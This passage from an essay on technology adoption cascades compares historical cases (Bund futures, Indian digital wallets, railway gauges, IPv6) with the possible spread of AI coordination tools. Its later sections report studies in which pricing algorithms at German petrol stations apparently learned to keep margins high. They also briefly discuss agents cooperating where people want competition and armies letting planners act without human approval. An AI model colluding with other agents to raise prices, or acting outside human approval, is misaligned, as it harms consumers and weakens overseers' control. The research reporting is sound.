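Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier buyers of A and B. From then on, both kinds of buyer choose A, so its lead keeps growing and the market is locked in.

A small lead can be enough to lock in a technology. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, ran the model with $b = 0.8$, $a = 0.2$ and $s = 0.01$, so that a lead of just over 60 buyers causes lock-in. All ten of their runs led to lock-in, though not always within the 10,000 purchases they simulated. They then made the losing technology ten times more attractive to everyone and the winner ten times less, but this never broke the lock-in.

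The same researchers found a weakness in the result. A lead of 60 in a market of 10,000 is a difference of 0.6%, which buyers probably would not notice. When the researchers had buyers follow their own taste unless the gap in market share was above 5%, nine runs out of ten produced no lock-in and both technologies survived. The same tended to happen when buyers gave up their favourite only for a gain of at least 5%. Lock-in is therefore more plausible where other buyers' choices affect them directly, as when a haulier cannot read a customer's messages, than where buyers have to infer those choices from market reports.

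Arthur's model helps explain which AI tool a sector will use, and therefore who will own that tool, but not whether the sector will adopt AI at all, because every buyer in the model buys something. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that escaping a lock-in requires a force other than the market and the technology, and they mainly suggest political decisions. For example, a government could require rival tools to exchange data, which would reduce the benefit of choosing the same supplier as everyone else.

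### Partners, rivals and examples to follow

Organisations push one another to adopt AI in different ways, some of which are more likely than others to lead to an abrupt shift. A port may need to be compatible with its partners, an army may fear a faster rival, and a public agency may copy agencies it respects. Most organisations feel some mixture of these pressures.

Compatibility matters most on freight platforms, where shippers offer loads and carriers bid for them. If shippers' software agents settle most loads within seconds, a carrier who responds by phone an hour later will find few loads left. Each shipper who automates makes working by phone less useful to carriers, and each carrier who automates in response makes automation more attractive to the remaining shippers. This comes close to the conditions in the table, with a large $g$ and similar firms.

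But the pressure is weaker if the platform also accepts bids by phone or e-mail, since a carrier can then reach automated shippers without buying anything. The pressure is also local. Hauliers of timber and of frozen fish serve different customers, so each group may tip at a different time, and the national total can then climb steadily even though adoption jumped within each group. Crowding could also slow adoption. Granovetter notes that diners avoid both empty and packed restaurants, and a carrier might likewise leave a platform on which thousands of agents bid for the same loads. A single dominant customer could also cause an abrupt shift by requiring all its carriers to join by a set date, but that would be one firm's decision rather than a cascade.

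Fear of a faster rival affects military command systems most. A headquarters that takes an hour to approve a plan is at a serious disadvantage against one that takes a minute. But this fear does not always produce a cascade. A commander who would want the tool whatever the other side did has an individual threshold of zero. If commanders on both sides are like this, they adopt the tool as soon as it works and they can pay for it, and the pace depends on procurement and training. A cascade requires commanders who would prefer to keep people in charge as long as the enemy does, but would stop once they believed the enemy had.

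Armies hide what they have, so each must act on what it believes about the others. People can misjudge how many others have joined, as Granovetter allows, and two armies that each overestimate the other's automation could both automate in response to a change that neither had made. Adoption is also unlikely to follow a smooth curve when only two or three powers are involved. Among allies, the pressure is more like that on users of a freight platform, since forces that fight together have to exchange plans and data.

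An army may take a decade to install and test a planning system, but it could then give up the power to direct operations in an afternoon. Allowing the system to act without a person's approval might take only a new order and a changed setting, and commanders would be most tempted to make that change in a crisis.

An individual threshold depends only on whether adopting is better than staying out, given what others have done, so it can't be used to judge whether the outcome is good for those who adopt. A carrier might adopt a tool to save money, or to stop rivals from taking its customers. In the second case, all the carriers could end up paying for the tool while each keeps the business it had before. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to break the law but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing.

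Public agencies are not usually trying to beat a competitor, and their performance is often hard to measure, so they are likely to imitate one another. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty copy what is common among their peers because it looks legitimate, whether or not it improves their performance. A benefits office can defend a tool that thirty other offices use more easily than one it chose alone, even if it never learns whether those offices are satisfied. But agencies that answer to different laws, budgets and elected officials will probably move at different times, in which case adoption through imitation would rise fairly smoothly.

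Organisations can adopt the same tool at the same time without imitating each other. In an example Granovetter takes from Max Weber, people on a street who open their umbrellas together are mostly responding to the rain. Agencies may likewise adopt a tool in the same year because a ministry told them to, or because their budgets were all cut. Imitation would also produce a jump in adoption, but only then would stopping the first few agencies have stopped the rest.

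### Two simulations from 2026

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates 1,000 firms over 100 periods and includes only one of these pressures, imitation. Digital firms grow by an average of 150% a period, with large random swings, while the others grow by 15%. Each firm watches about four others and adopts when a large enough share of them are digital. In some runs a firm counts all of these neighbours, and in others it counts only those currently worth more than itself. In a third set of runs, used for comparison, every firm has the same fixed chance of adopting in each period, regardless of its neighbours.

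They counted a run as a cascade if at least half the firms adopted, adoption went from 10% to 50% within 45 periods, and it rose by at least two percentage points in some single period. With 1% of firms digital at the start, the rules led to very different results:

| Firms adopt by | Typical final adoption | Runs with a cascade | Periods from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying successful neighbours | 90% | 99% | 19 |
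| Copying all neighbours | 1.2% | 0% | never got there |
| Fixed chance | 50% | 0% | 83 |

Almirall and colleagues conclude that, in their model, the technology spreads because visibly winning firms have it, not because it has become common. Much of this contrast comes from the model's settings. The average firm needs 70% agreement, so under the rule that counts every neighbour, three of its four neighbours must be digital, but only one firm in a hundred starts digital. A digital firm's value also grows so fast that it soon overtakes its neighbours, after which the only firms worth more than a typical traditional one are digital. Under other conditions, copying the crowd can produce a cascade, as it does among the people in Granovetter's square.

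The "misfits" of the title are firms with unusually low individual thresholds. Cascades occurred in 20% of runs when all firms had the same threshold, and in 86% when 5% of firms were much more receptive and the others slightly less, so that the average did not change. Spread has a similar effect in Granovetter's normal distribution. However, in a further test that compared interventions of equal size, lowering everyone's threshold sometimes worked better than making a few firms much more receptive. The position of the first digital firms also mattered. Cascades followed in 47% of runs if these firms were placed at random, in more than 85% if they had many connections or linked separate groups, and in 16% if they were all in one cluster.

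The cascades also depend on digital firms growing much faster than the rest. They were rare when digital firms grew twice as fast and disappeared when they grew only 1.5 times as fast. They also disappeared when firms with four neighbours needed to see two successful examples instead of one, though many occurred again with fifty neighbours and a larger, well-placed group of first adopters. There were none with a hundred or more neighbours, which Almirall and colleagues link to the limits of human attention. The simulated firms have no such limits, so this explanation is an interpretation rather than a result of the simulation.

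A digital firm in this model earns the same whether it is the only one or one of a thousand, so the simulation does not test the effects of compatibility or rivalry. It is also not fitted to real firms. The speed of its cascades is unclear because a period is one cycle in which firms observe each other and adjust, not a fixed length of time. Few people would call the climb from 10% to 50% sudden if a cycle takes a year, because it would then last nineteen years.

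Compatibility is central to Kikuchi's model, in which adoption spreads among banks that are near each other or do business together. Below a critical level, adoption spreads slowly through these links and fades unless something renews it. Above that level, sudden jumps in adoption become far more frequent. In a simulated network of 30 institutions with a critical level of 35%, a temporary push to five of them left adoption at 4.6%, while a push to eighteen left it at 67.3%. Pushes of one or two periods had almost no lasting effect, but pushes of four or seven periods raised adoption to between 37% and 45%.

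This shows how a temporary subsidy could have a permanent effect, but it is not evidence that such a threshold exists, because the model includes a switch that raises the rate of jumps once adoption passes the critical level. In the table above, by contrast, the jump follows from what each organisation stands to gain. The larger push also reached 60% of the institutions directly, well over the critical 35%.

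Kikuchi then turns to real data on how 17 of the world's largest banks adopted SWIFT gpi, an upgrade to the system that carries payment messages between banks. Five banks joined at the launch in February 2017, six more in the first hundred days, and the last six by day 305. Adoption slowed from about 1.8 banks a month over the first hundred days to about 0.9 a month after that. This counts against Kikuchi's reading that the network passed its threshold when the five founders joined, because adoption should then have sped up. The founders had also agreed to start together, so their entry, at least, was planned rather than a chain reaction.

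Better-connected banks adopted earlier, as the model implies, but they were also bigger. Once the analysis controls for size, the effect of connections is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Every bank in the sample adopted within a year, so the data include no network where adoption stalled to compare with this one. An ordinary S-shaped curve fits the data at least as well as a cascade does.

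Neither simulation uses individual thresholds measured in real organisations. Measuring them is difficult because a threshold can be observed only when someone acts. Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopt. He reports that David Dozier used records from 18 Korean villages to estimate how women's circumstances related to their thresholds for taking up family planning, then predicted adoption in five others. The model predicted far better than standard methods when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but did worse when they explained less. Even the good results need caution, because Dozier could not have measured some of the circumstances he used until adoption was under way.

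## Past adoption cascades and what they show

The simulated firms and banks jumped to a new technology under rules that the simulations' designers chose, so real industries are a better test. Economists have measured several rapid changes in markets or industries, and three have records good enough to show what drove the change and who gained power from it. Electric motors and the internet's newer addressing system also had clear advantages but took decades to spread.

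### How London lost the Bund

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. In the 1990s, one of the most heavily traded futures in the world was on the Bund, the German government's ten-year bond. Two exchanges offered almost identical contracts. Traders at the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) called out their bids on a trading floor, while those at the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt, renamed Eurex in 1998, traded on screens.

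Traders prefer a busy exchange because a large order there moves the price less. Each trader who joins makes the exchange slightly cheaper for everyone else, and in theory this adoption externality should pull all the trading into one place. *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005) measures such a shift in Bund futures, from LIFFE to its rival exchange DTB. LIFFE had about 65% of the trading at the start of 1997 and lost all of it within 21 months. Its share fell by about 1.1 percentage points a month during 1997, then by an average of 8 points a month from January to July 1998. By that July, DTB had more than 95% of the market.

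An ordinary logistic curve, on which the odds grow at a constant rate, does not fit these figures. DTB's odds (its share divided by LIFFE's) rose from about 0.5 to at most 1 during 1997, then to at least 19 by July 1998. They grew at least seven times as fast in 1998 as in 1997.

To find out why the pace changed, Pirrong used records of individual trades to estimate the cost of trading on each exchange. One cost is the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell. Spreads were similar on the two exchanges, and LIFFE's did not widen much until its share had fallen below a fifth. The other is price impact, how far an order of a given size moves the price. Price impact was clearly lower in London in mid-1997, roughly equal on the two exchanges by the end of the year, and much lower in Frankfurt from March 1998.

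The relationship between price impact and trading volume helps explain the late collapse. Price impact hardly changed as daily trading fell from 200,000 contracts to 120,000, but it rose steeply as trading fell from 120,000 to 40,000. An exchange could therefore lose a good deal of business before it became noticeably worse to trade on, and then deteriorate quickly.

Fees mattered too. On 1 January 1998, DTB abolished its admission and annual fees for most members and capped each user's trading fees at 4,500 marks a year, after which it charged no fee on further trades. DTB's share rose by 17 points that month, its biggest monthly gain. LIFFE did not cut its own fees until 27 March. For a large trader ordering 100 contracts, LIFFE had been about $4 a contract cheaper in October, but by January DTB was about 50 cents cheaper. Pirrong warns that his method probably exaggerates the differences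 for large orders. He concludes that a gap of around 3% of total trading costs was enough to tip the market.

This shift looks abrupt in a parameter. But the fee cut came in the same month that DTB overtook LIFFE, so the figures cannot fully separate the effect of lower fees from the attraction of a bigger exchange. Pirrong thinks both were necessary. He estimates that the same fee cut would have failed in June 1997 for all but fairly small orders, because London's advantage in price impact was still too large. Similarly, the effect of the last €1,000 cut in the price of the imaginary coordination tool depended on the earlier cuts.

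DTB also needed its owners' help to get that close. Trades on a new exchange with little volume move prices a lot, however cheap its screens are to run. The German banks that owned DTB solved this problem by sending it their own orders. In 1997, German members still accounted for about 81% of its volume.

### The eight years before the collapse

DTB launched its Bund contract in November 1990, and the first days were disappointing. By mid-1991, leading German banks had informally agreed to stand ready to buy and sell there at any time, which raised DTB's market share to almost 20%. The share stayed near 30% from 1992 to 1996. An observer in 1995 could reasonably have concluded that the market had settled into two stable parts.

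The economists Estelle Cantillon and Pai-Ling Yin studied this longer period by tracing the monthly exchange memberships of 578 financial groups from 1990 to 1999. Members of an exchange can send orders to it directly, while everyone else has to pay a broker. The study found that DTB grew mainly by attracting groups that had belonged to neither exchange. Some 285 such groups joined, although about fifty of them did so when DTB opened, before it traded the Bund. At most 75 groups came from LIFFE's membership, and most of those remained LIFFE members.

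Cantillon and Yin's explanation changed as their work went on. Their preliminary draft, *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (2007), treated wider access as the main cause. At first, only firms with an office in Germany could trade on DTB. From January 1996, a European directive let firms trade from anywhere in the European Union, and American regulators soon allowed access from the United States. The draft treated liquidity, meaning how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, as a secondary cause.

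The version that replaced the draft, Cantillon and Yin's *Competition between Exchanges* (2008), largely withdrew that conclusion. Using a fuller model, they simulated what would have happened if joining DTB from abroad had stayed as difficult as it was in 1990. DTB's membership hardly changed, which makes wider access a weak explanation. Abolishing the admission fee from the start would have had a much larger effect, bringing DTB half of all memberships at least a year and a half sooner. In this account, German banks supplied the early volume, and DTB then attracted traders who cared less about liquidity or who liked its other products. An incomplete 2010 revision of the paper adds that these other differences between the exchanges influenced membership more than liquidity did.

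Cantillon and Yin's later work contradicts Pirrong less than it may seem to, because he studied where people traded and they studied which exchanges people joined. In 2008 they acknowledged that their results do not explain why the market tipped when it did. Trading volume shifted sharply in early 1998, but they find no such break in membership, which changed gradually. A survey of how many hauliers had an AI tool could mislead in the same way, because the share of loads that the tool allocates might jump long after most hauliers had installed it.

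Control over the market passed from London to Frankfurt. LIFFE's members owned the exchange and could influence its fees, hours and rules. DTB's members had no shares or votes, so a firm that moved its trading there went from part-owner to customer. The firm still decided what to buy and sell, and could still stop trading the Bund altogether. But it lost its say in how the market worked and, once London's trading had gone, it had no rival exchange to turn to.

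LIFFE had time to notice its decline, since its market share had been falling for a year before the collapse, but it took almost three months to answer the fee cut of January 1998. How abrupt the shift was therefore depended partly on how slowly LIFFE responded. A former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, whom Pirrong quotes, thought such contests were decided early and that an exchange with 45 percent of the market had already lost.

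### Indian shopkeepers and the missing cash

On the evening of 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that the two highest-denomination banknotes, which made up 86.4% of the cash in circulation by value, were no longer valid. People had about two months to deposit the old notes, but the new ones arrived slowly and banks limited withdrawals. People could still use the money in their bank accounts for electronic payments. The cash supply returned to normal soon after January 2017.

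Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, used this shortage to study how retailers adopted an electronic wallet, a phone app that lets customers pay from their bank accounts. Their data came from the largest Indian provider of electronic payments other than debit cards. The wallet is a good test because it was easy to adopt: a shopkeeper needed only a phone and a bank account, and paid no fee to use it. Cost was therefore unlikely to be the main reason any retailers had not adopted it before the shortage. A more plausible reason is that few customers had the wallet, and few wanted it because few shops accepted it.

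Much else changed in India that winter, so a national rise in wallet use would be weak evidence that the cash shortage caused adoption. Crouzet and colleagues therefore compared districts. New notes reached the public through "chest banks", local branches responsible for distributing currency. Districts where chest banks had a smaller role in local banking suffered a worse shortage, and they also adopted wallets more.

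Adoption also outlasted the shortage. This is weak evidence of a cascade, because a retailer who has installed a free app has little reason to delete it. Stronger evidence is that in the districts that had been hit harder, more shops continued to join each month even after cash had returned. A shopkeeper who joined in the spring of 2017 was no longer short of banknotes, so something else must have made the wallet attractive, and the obvious candidate is the number of people already using it.

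These later adopters might also have simply heard about the wallet from their neighbours. The researchers looked at how early adopters used the wallet over time, compared places where people were more and less likely to learn from one another, and surveyed consumers and retailers. They judge that the growing number of users mattered more than learning, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

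They then fitted a model to the data to estimate how much of the response came from complementarities, the extra benefit each user gets when others use the wallet too. Without them, adoption in the medium run would have been 45% lower and declining. So a little over half of the response in the model did not depend on a cascade, because the shortage itself gave retailers a good reason to adopt.

The shock also had a larger effect, both at first and in the long run, in districts near cities where the wallet was already common. Distance to these cities did not predict the use of mobile phones or online loans, which makes it less likely that these districts were just quicker to take up any new technology.

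A district already close to the unstable point in the earlier table of prices and adopters could cross it during the shortage, while one that started far below it would drift back. A short shock can therefore widen the gap between places. According to the model, a shortage half as severe at the start but twice as long would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% and left districts more alike.

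This evidence is better than Kikuchi's simulation of a temporary push because it shows how retailers responded to a real event, and the districts did not all reach the same level of adoption. But it is not direct evidence of a sharp threshold, because responses would also be stronger near existing users if the benefits of joining rose smoothly with the number of users.

The episode shifted less control than its speed suggests. The wallet company gained many users in two months and presumably more influence over how shops are paid. But once cash came back, retailers could still accept it, so they could drop the wallet without serious harm. The most abrupt use of power was the government's decision to invalidate most of the country's cash immediately and without warning, which reduced people's spending for a time.

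### Two days to move 13,000 miles of track

For most of the nineteenth century, many railways in the American South had rails five feet apart, while the standard elsewhere was 4 feet 8½ inches. At the boundary, workers had to move freight to different wagons or lift the wagon bodies and put different wheels underneath. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, the southern railways moved one rail three inches inwards along about 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was half an inch wider than the standard, close enough for the same wagons to run on both.

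Those two days ended a long process. The Illinois Central had converted its southern lines in 1881, and the Mobile and Ohio followed in 1885. Both could then carry northern freight without a change of gauge, which put pressure on their competitors. Early in 1886, the remaining railways met in Atlanta and agreed on a gauge and a date. Over the following months, crews drove spikes at the new position of the rail and removed many of the old ones, while workshops altered engines and wagons. By the agreed date, the main remaining task was to move the rail. Rehearsed plans are often carried out this quickly, as Germany's mobilisation by rail was in 1914.

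The economist Daniel Gross studied the conversion in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020). Most of the railways belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which set freight rates and divided up the traffic. Gross used the cartel's detailed shipment records to compare freight that went all the way by rail with freight that went part of the way by steamship on the same routes, before and after the conversion. Steamships make a good comparison because their cargo did not have to cross the boundary between the gauges.

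Traffic shifted strongly from steamships to railways, but the total amount of freight on these routes did not rise measurably, and prices did not fall. The railways had removed a costly obstacle, yet the cartel still set the rates, so shippers saw little of the saving. Gross argues that collusion may have made the conversion possible, since the cartel let its members act together and keep the gains.

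The railways were like Farrell and Saloner's mildly keen firms, each of which would switch if the others did. A railway that converted alone would have gained links with the North but lost those with its southern neighbours. The cartel's meeting solved this by replacing a series of separate decisions with one agreement. The early conversions put pressure on the remaining railways, as in a cascade, but 1886 is a better example of organisations finding a way to promise one another that they will all move.

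The conversion also did not come suddenly, since shippers, steamship lines and railway workers could learn the date months in advance. The notice was of little help to the steamship lines, which could not make railway gauges incompatible again. Still, anyone who wanted to object, seek a new contract or appeal to a legislature had time to do so. The railways gained business from the steamship lines, but the power to set prices stayed with those who already had it.

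### Motors and addresses that took decades

Factories began using electric motors in the 1880s. According to the economic historian Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), motors accounted for about 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, a little over half in 1920 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures takes about 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

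Factories were slow to adopt electric motors, even though the motors worked well. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David explained that factories had been built around a single steam engine, which turned long shafts connected to each machine by belts. Replacing the engine with one large motor brought modest savings. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because machines could then stand wherever the work required and buildings no longer had to support the shafts. But that meant redesigning the factory, and an owner whose old plant still worked had good reason to wait until it wore out.

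A factory also gained little when its neighbor installed electric motors. More customers could make electricity cheaper, but a mill with motors could still trade with a mill that used steam. The threshold model predicts a smooth rise in adoption when other factories' choices matter so little and factories differ so much, and the figures roughly match this.

The internet's addressing system is a harder case for the simplest reading of the model, because compatibility is central to it. Every device needs an address to receive data, and IPv4, the version in general use, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published the specification for a replacement, IPv6, in 1995, and the central reserve of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. By Google's count, the share of its users who reach it over IPv6 was below 1% in mid-2012, about 10% at the start of 2016, and still a little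 below half in 2025.

The share of Google's users on IPv6 roughly doubled every year between 2012 and 2016, which would have misled anyone looking for a cascade, because growth then slowed. If the odds (the ratio of users with IPv6 to users without it) had kept doubling every year, IPv6 would have reached half of Google's users by early 2019.

The strong need for compatibility favoured IPv4. A device that has only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so early adopters had to pay for IPv6 while still running IPv4. Most of the savings would come only when nearly everybody had moved. Meanwhile, network operators found ways to let many devices share one IPv4 address, and organisations sold their spare addresses. The shortage arrived slowly and these workarounds made it bearable, whereas in India cash disappeared overnight and retailers had few other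 ways to be paid.

The adoption of IPv6 shifted little control between parties. Electric motors may have shifted more, despite spreading slowly. A manufacturer with a steam engine needed coal but produced its own power. Many early electric factories had their own generators, but over time more of them bought electricity from a utility. A factory that had scrapped its steam engine could not easily go back if the supply failed or the price rose.

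### What a collection of famous cases leaves out

The Bund case is well known because the whole market moved. Cantillon and Yin point out that no exchange had repeated this by 2008, and that most attempts to take over a contract from an established exchange had failed. Pirrong likewise expects tipping to be the exception. A new exchange needs powerful customers willing to send it orders before it is a good place to trade, and an established exchange that responds slowly.

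Eurex tested this when it entered the American market for Treasury futures, which are contracts on US government bonds. It again offered low fees, with large rebates for its ten biggest customers. This time the Chicago Board of Trade cut its fees just before Eurex began trading, and no group of local banks backed Eurex. When Pirrong wrote, after the first months of competition, Eurex had won only a trivial share of the market.

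Studying only the successes would give a misleading idea of what these conditions can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 new exchanges open and 20 of them have a powerful sponsor. Four of the sponsored exchanges take over their market, as does one of the other 80. Sponsorship helps a great deal, raising the chance of success from about 1% to 20%, but 16 of the 20 sponsored exchanges still fail. A historian who looks only at the five successes will find that 80% had a sponsor and, without seeing those 16 failures, may conclude that sponsorship usually leads to success.

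Markets that never tip are also easy to forget. In *Competition between Exchanges*, Cantillon and Yin (2011) ask why trading in a single security is so often split between several exchanges when theory suggests that it should collect in one. Part of their earlier answer is that traders could use brokers or join more than one exchange. A broker gives a firm access to an exchange it has not joined, which weakens the pressure to follow others. Cantillon and Yin estimated in 2010 that the option of joining both exchanges in the Bund market delayed tipping by a few years.

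Slow cases can be chosen selectively too. IPv6 is well known partly because it has taken so long, and people write little about technologies that spread at an ordinary pace. We therefore cannot estimate from these five cases how often adoption jumps. The Indian study is least affected by this problem because it includes districts with weak responses as well as strong ones, although all of them faced the same extraordinary shock.

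A fair sample of AI coordination tools would include every tool offered to a given group of organisations, whether or not it caught on. For freight platforms, it would include the negotiating agents that shippers tried and dropped, and the regions where telephone booking continued. A list of the tools that now dominate their markets would omit these cases.

### How the length of the record changes the answer

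Most of these transitions can look either sudden or slow, depending on when the record starts. The table compares the quickest part of each transition with a longer period.

| Transition | Quickest part | Longer view |
|---|---|---|
| Bund futures | Nearly 50 percentage points of trading in six months | Almost eight years from DTB's first Bund contract to its complete victory |
| Indian wallets | A surge during two months of scarce cash | New shops still joining at a higher rate after cash returned |
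| Southern railway gauge | Two days | Five years from the Illinois Central's conversion |
| Factory motors | Nearly 50 points in about two decades | More than forty years from first use to 78% |
| IPv6 | Nearly 40 points in about nine years | Thirty years after publication, still below half of Google's users |

LIFFE's managers had to deal with the quick phase, the six months in 1998, whatever had happened since 1990. But the earlier years show when they could have acted. DTB's market share was stuck near 30% for several years, and a fee cut during that time might have kept it there. By early 1998, the same cut would have had much less effect.

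Infrequent measurements can also hide a jump. Devine's series for factory motors has years between its points and adds up thousands of plants, any of which could have switched from steam to electricity over a weekend. This matters for infrastructure because people depend on particular systems. If one port a year hands its berth planning to software, the industry changes gradually, but each handover can be sudden for the ships and hauliers that use that port.

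### When fast adoption changes who is in charge

In these five cases, the speed of adoption was a poor guide to how much control shifted. Southern railways converted in two days, but the same cartel still set prices. Indian retailers adopted the wallet within weeks, but could go back to cash. Trading firms in London lost their influence over the Bund market within about two years, and factory owners may have become dependent on electricity companies over several decades. Whether the old option survived seems to matter more. Cash returned in India, but London's Bund market was gone, and an owner who had scrapped a steam engine would have had to buy another.

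None of the five technologies took over the decisions that AI coordination tools are meant to make. DTB's system matched orders, but traders decided which orders to place. A wallet transfers a payment that somebody has chosen to make. We can therefore learn something from these cases about how organisations come to depend on a shared system and its owner, but much less about what happens when people stop directing the work. Adoption figures also would not show when an organisation first lets its AI planner act without approval.

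AI could also spread differently from earlier technologies. Installing software doesn't require moving rails or rebuilding a factory, so some of the delays that held back electric motors may be shorter. But a good AI tool might also read a customer's e-mail, fill in another company's form and translate between two incompatible systems. It would then do for a haulier roughly what a broker did for a trader who belonged to only one exchange. The haulier would feel less pressure to buy the same tool when other firms adopted it, and the market would be less likely to tip towards a single supplier.

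The Indian case suggests a more specific way AI adoption could jump. Suppose a strike or an epidemic leaves a group of ports without planners for two months, and they turn to AI tools to keep ships moving. If few shipping lines and neighbouring ports use compatible tools, most of the group may go back to their old methods when the planners return. If many already do, the ports may keep the tools, and others may continue to adopt them after the emergency. The same strike could have very different effects in two regions, even if planners in both were equally good at their jobs.

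## What happens when automated systems deal with one another

The first haulier to buy a negotiating agent uses it to negotiate with people. The agent bids for a load, and a dispatcher reads the bid, may call a competitor, and replies a few hours later. Once the shipper also has an agent, the two programs respond to each other within seconds, perhaps without either company knowing how they behave together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to deal with each other. Agents may fail to cooperate when people want them to, or cooperate when people want them to compete.

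Dealings between two automated systems are rare at first. If a share $p$ of organisations use automated systems and organisations deal with one another at random, both sides are automated in a share $p^2$ of dealings. That is 1% of dealings at 10% adoption, 25% at 50%, and 81% at 90%. Going from 10% to 20% adoption adds only three percentage points, while going from 80% to 90% adds seventeen. Early trials can therefore go well for years and still provide little evidence about a market in which nearly everyone has automated. The growth is smooth, so it does not itself create a threshold for the industry as a whole, but dealings between any two organisations become automated on both sides as soon as the second one adopts.

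### Two petrol stations in one postcode

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013 they have had to report every price change in real time so that drivers can compare prices. Pricing software, which became widely available in Germany in 2017, can use the same data. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

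No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, a statistical test identified the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

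Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that did not could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that already had. A brand's head office can subsidise the software or train staff to use it, and its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at a single station.

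The study measured margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price of fuel. Margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, if both stations adopted, but did not change if only one did.

A simple calculation suggests why both stations have to adopt. Suppose they sell equal amounts at a margin $m$, and one of them cuts its price very slightly. It takes all the customers until the other responds, $\tau$ days later. Both then earn a lower margin $c$ for $T$ days before prices recover. The cut pays if

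$$m\,\tau > (m-c)\,T$$

In an invented example with margins of 12 and 8 cents and a one-day price slump, a cut pays only if the rival takes more than eight hours to respond. A manager who sets prices every morning often takes longer than that, but software can respond within minutes. If both stations have such software, neither gains by cutting. If only one has it, that station can still profit by undercutting the manager next door, so the high price does not last.

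The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. Where both stations had adopted the software, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also undercut the cheaper one less often. Margins did not start to rise until about a year after the second station adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs had to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. If the software had been bad at competing, margins should have risen immediately.

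The effect therefore depended on the second station adopting the software, and it was slow to appear. A regulator who checked such a town after six months would probably have found nothing wrong. National figures would not have helped much either. If 30% of stations used the software and each adopted it independently, both stations would have it in only 9% of two-station postcodes. The real figure may differ because stations of the same brand tend to adopt together.

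The estimated effect differs between versions of the study. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated a rise of 28% where both stations adopted. In a 2023 summary of the version the journal accepted, Clark and Ershov report four markers of adoption instead of three, adoption by about 20% of stations, and an average rise of roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, the rise was almost 40% where all of them adopted. In the published article (2024), the main pattern is still that margins in these small markets increase only if every station adopts.

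### What later pricing studies add

Later simulations support the idea that pricing programs can keep prices high, but not that they usually will. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) repeats a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which programs learn to set prices by trial and error. The programs again settled on prices above the competitive level. Their profit gains were 70% to 90%, on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly.

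Whether competing pricing programs keep prices high depends heavily on how they learn. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) ran several learning methods against one another for 250,000 rounds. Prices stayed high only when one method, which keeps trying prices it has too little evidence to rule out, played against a copy of itself. In all other cases, prices ended up close to competitive levels.

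High prices also do not prove that programs have learned to collude. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that each maximise their current profit and cannot communicate or punish each other. Their prices still sometimes rise to collusive levels, then fall back. The German study offers more evidence than high prices, because it also found the delay and the rapid matching of price cuts. But it could not observe which software each station used. If both stations buy from the same supplier, the supplier's program could coordinate them directly by pooling their data, which is a different problem from two separate programs learning to match each other.

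Station owners still control their own stations. They can override or cancel the software, although its developers say that most customers let it run without human intervention. Drivers have lost some influence, because they could once punish a station for high prices by going to its rival. Competition authorities are in a weak position too. Clark and Ershov explain that the legal test in most countries is whether firms communicated with each other, and a firm that buys pricing software on its own has not done so. We also do not know whether margins would fall again if one station dropped the software, because the study observed stations adopting it but not dropping it.

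### How a group of agents settles on a letter

AI agents sometimes have to agree on something that has no best answer. Freight agents, for example, might need a common label for a type of cargo, and any label will do if they all use it. Researchers study such conventions with the naming game, which *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes in its simplest form. Two randomly chosen members of a group meet, and one says a word. If the listener already knows the word, both forget all their other words. If not, the listener learns it. After enough meetings everyone uses the same word, though nobody chose it for the group.

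Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play a version of this game. Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model. In each game, two copies each picked a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each copy had a record of only its own last five games and no information that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the group had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round.

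In one test, agents running Llama 3.1 had only two letters to choose from, Q and M. An agent whose first letter matched its partner's used it again 99.4% of the time, and one whose letter did not match switched 97.3% of the time. These habits would spread either letter equally well, but the agents' later choices favoured M. After failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q in only 45%. Groups therefore tended towards M. Agents with no history showed no clear preference, so testing them one at a time would have missed this bias.

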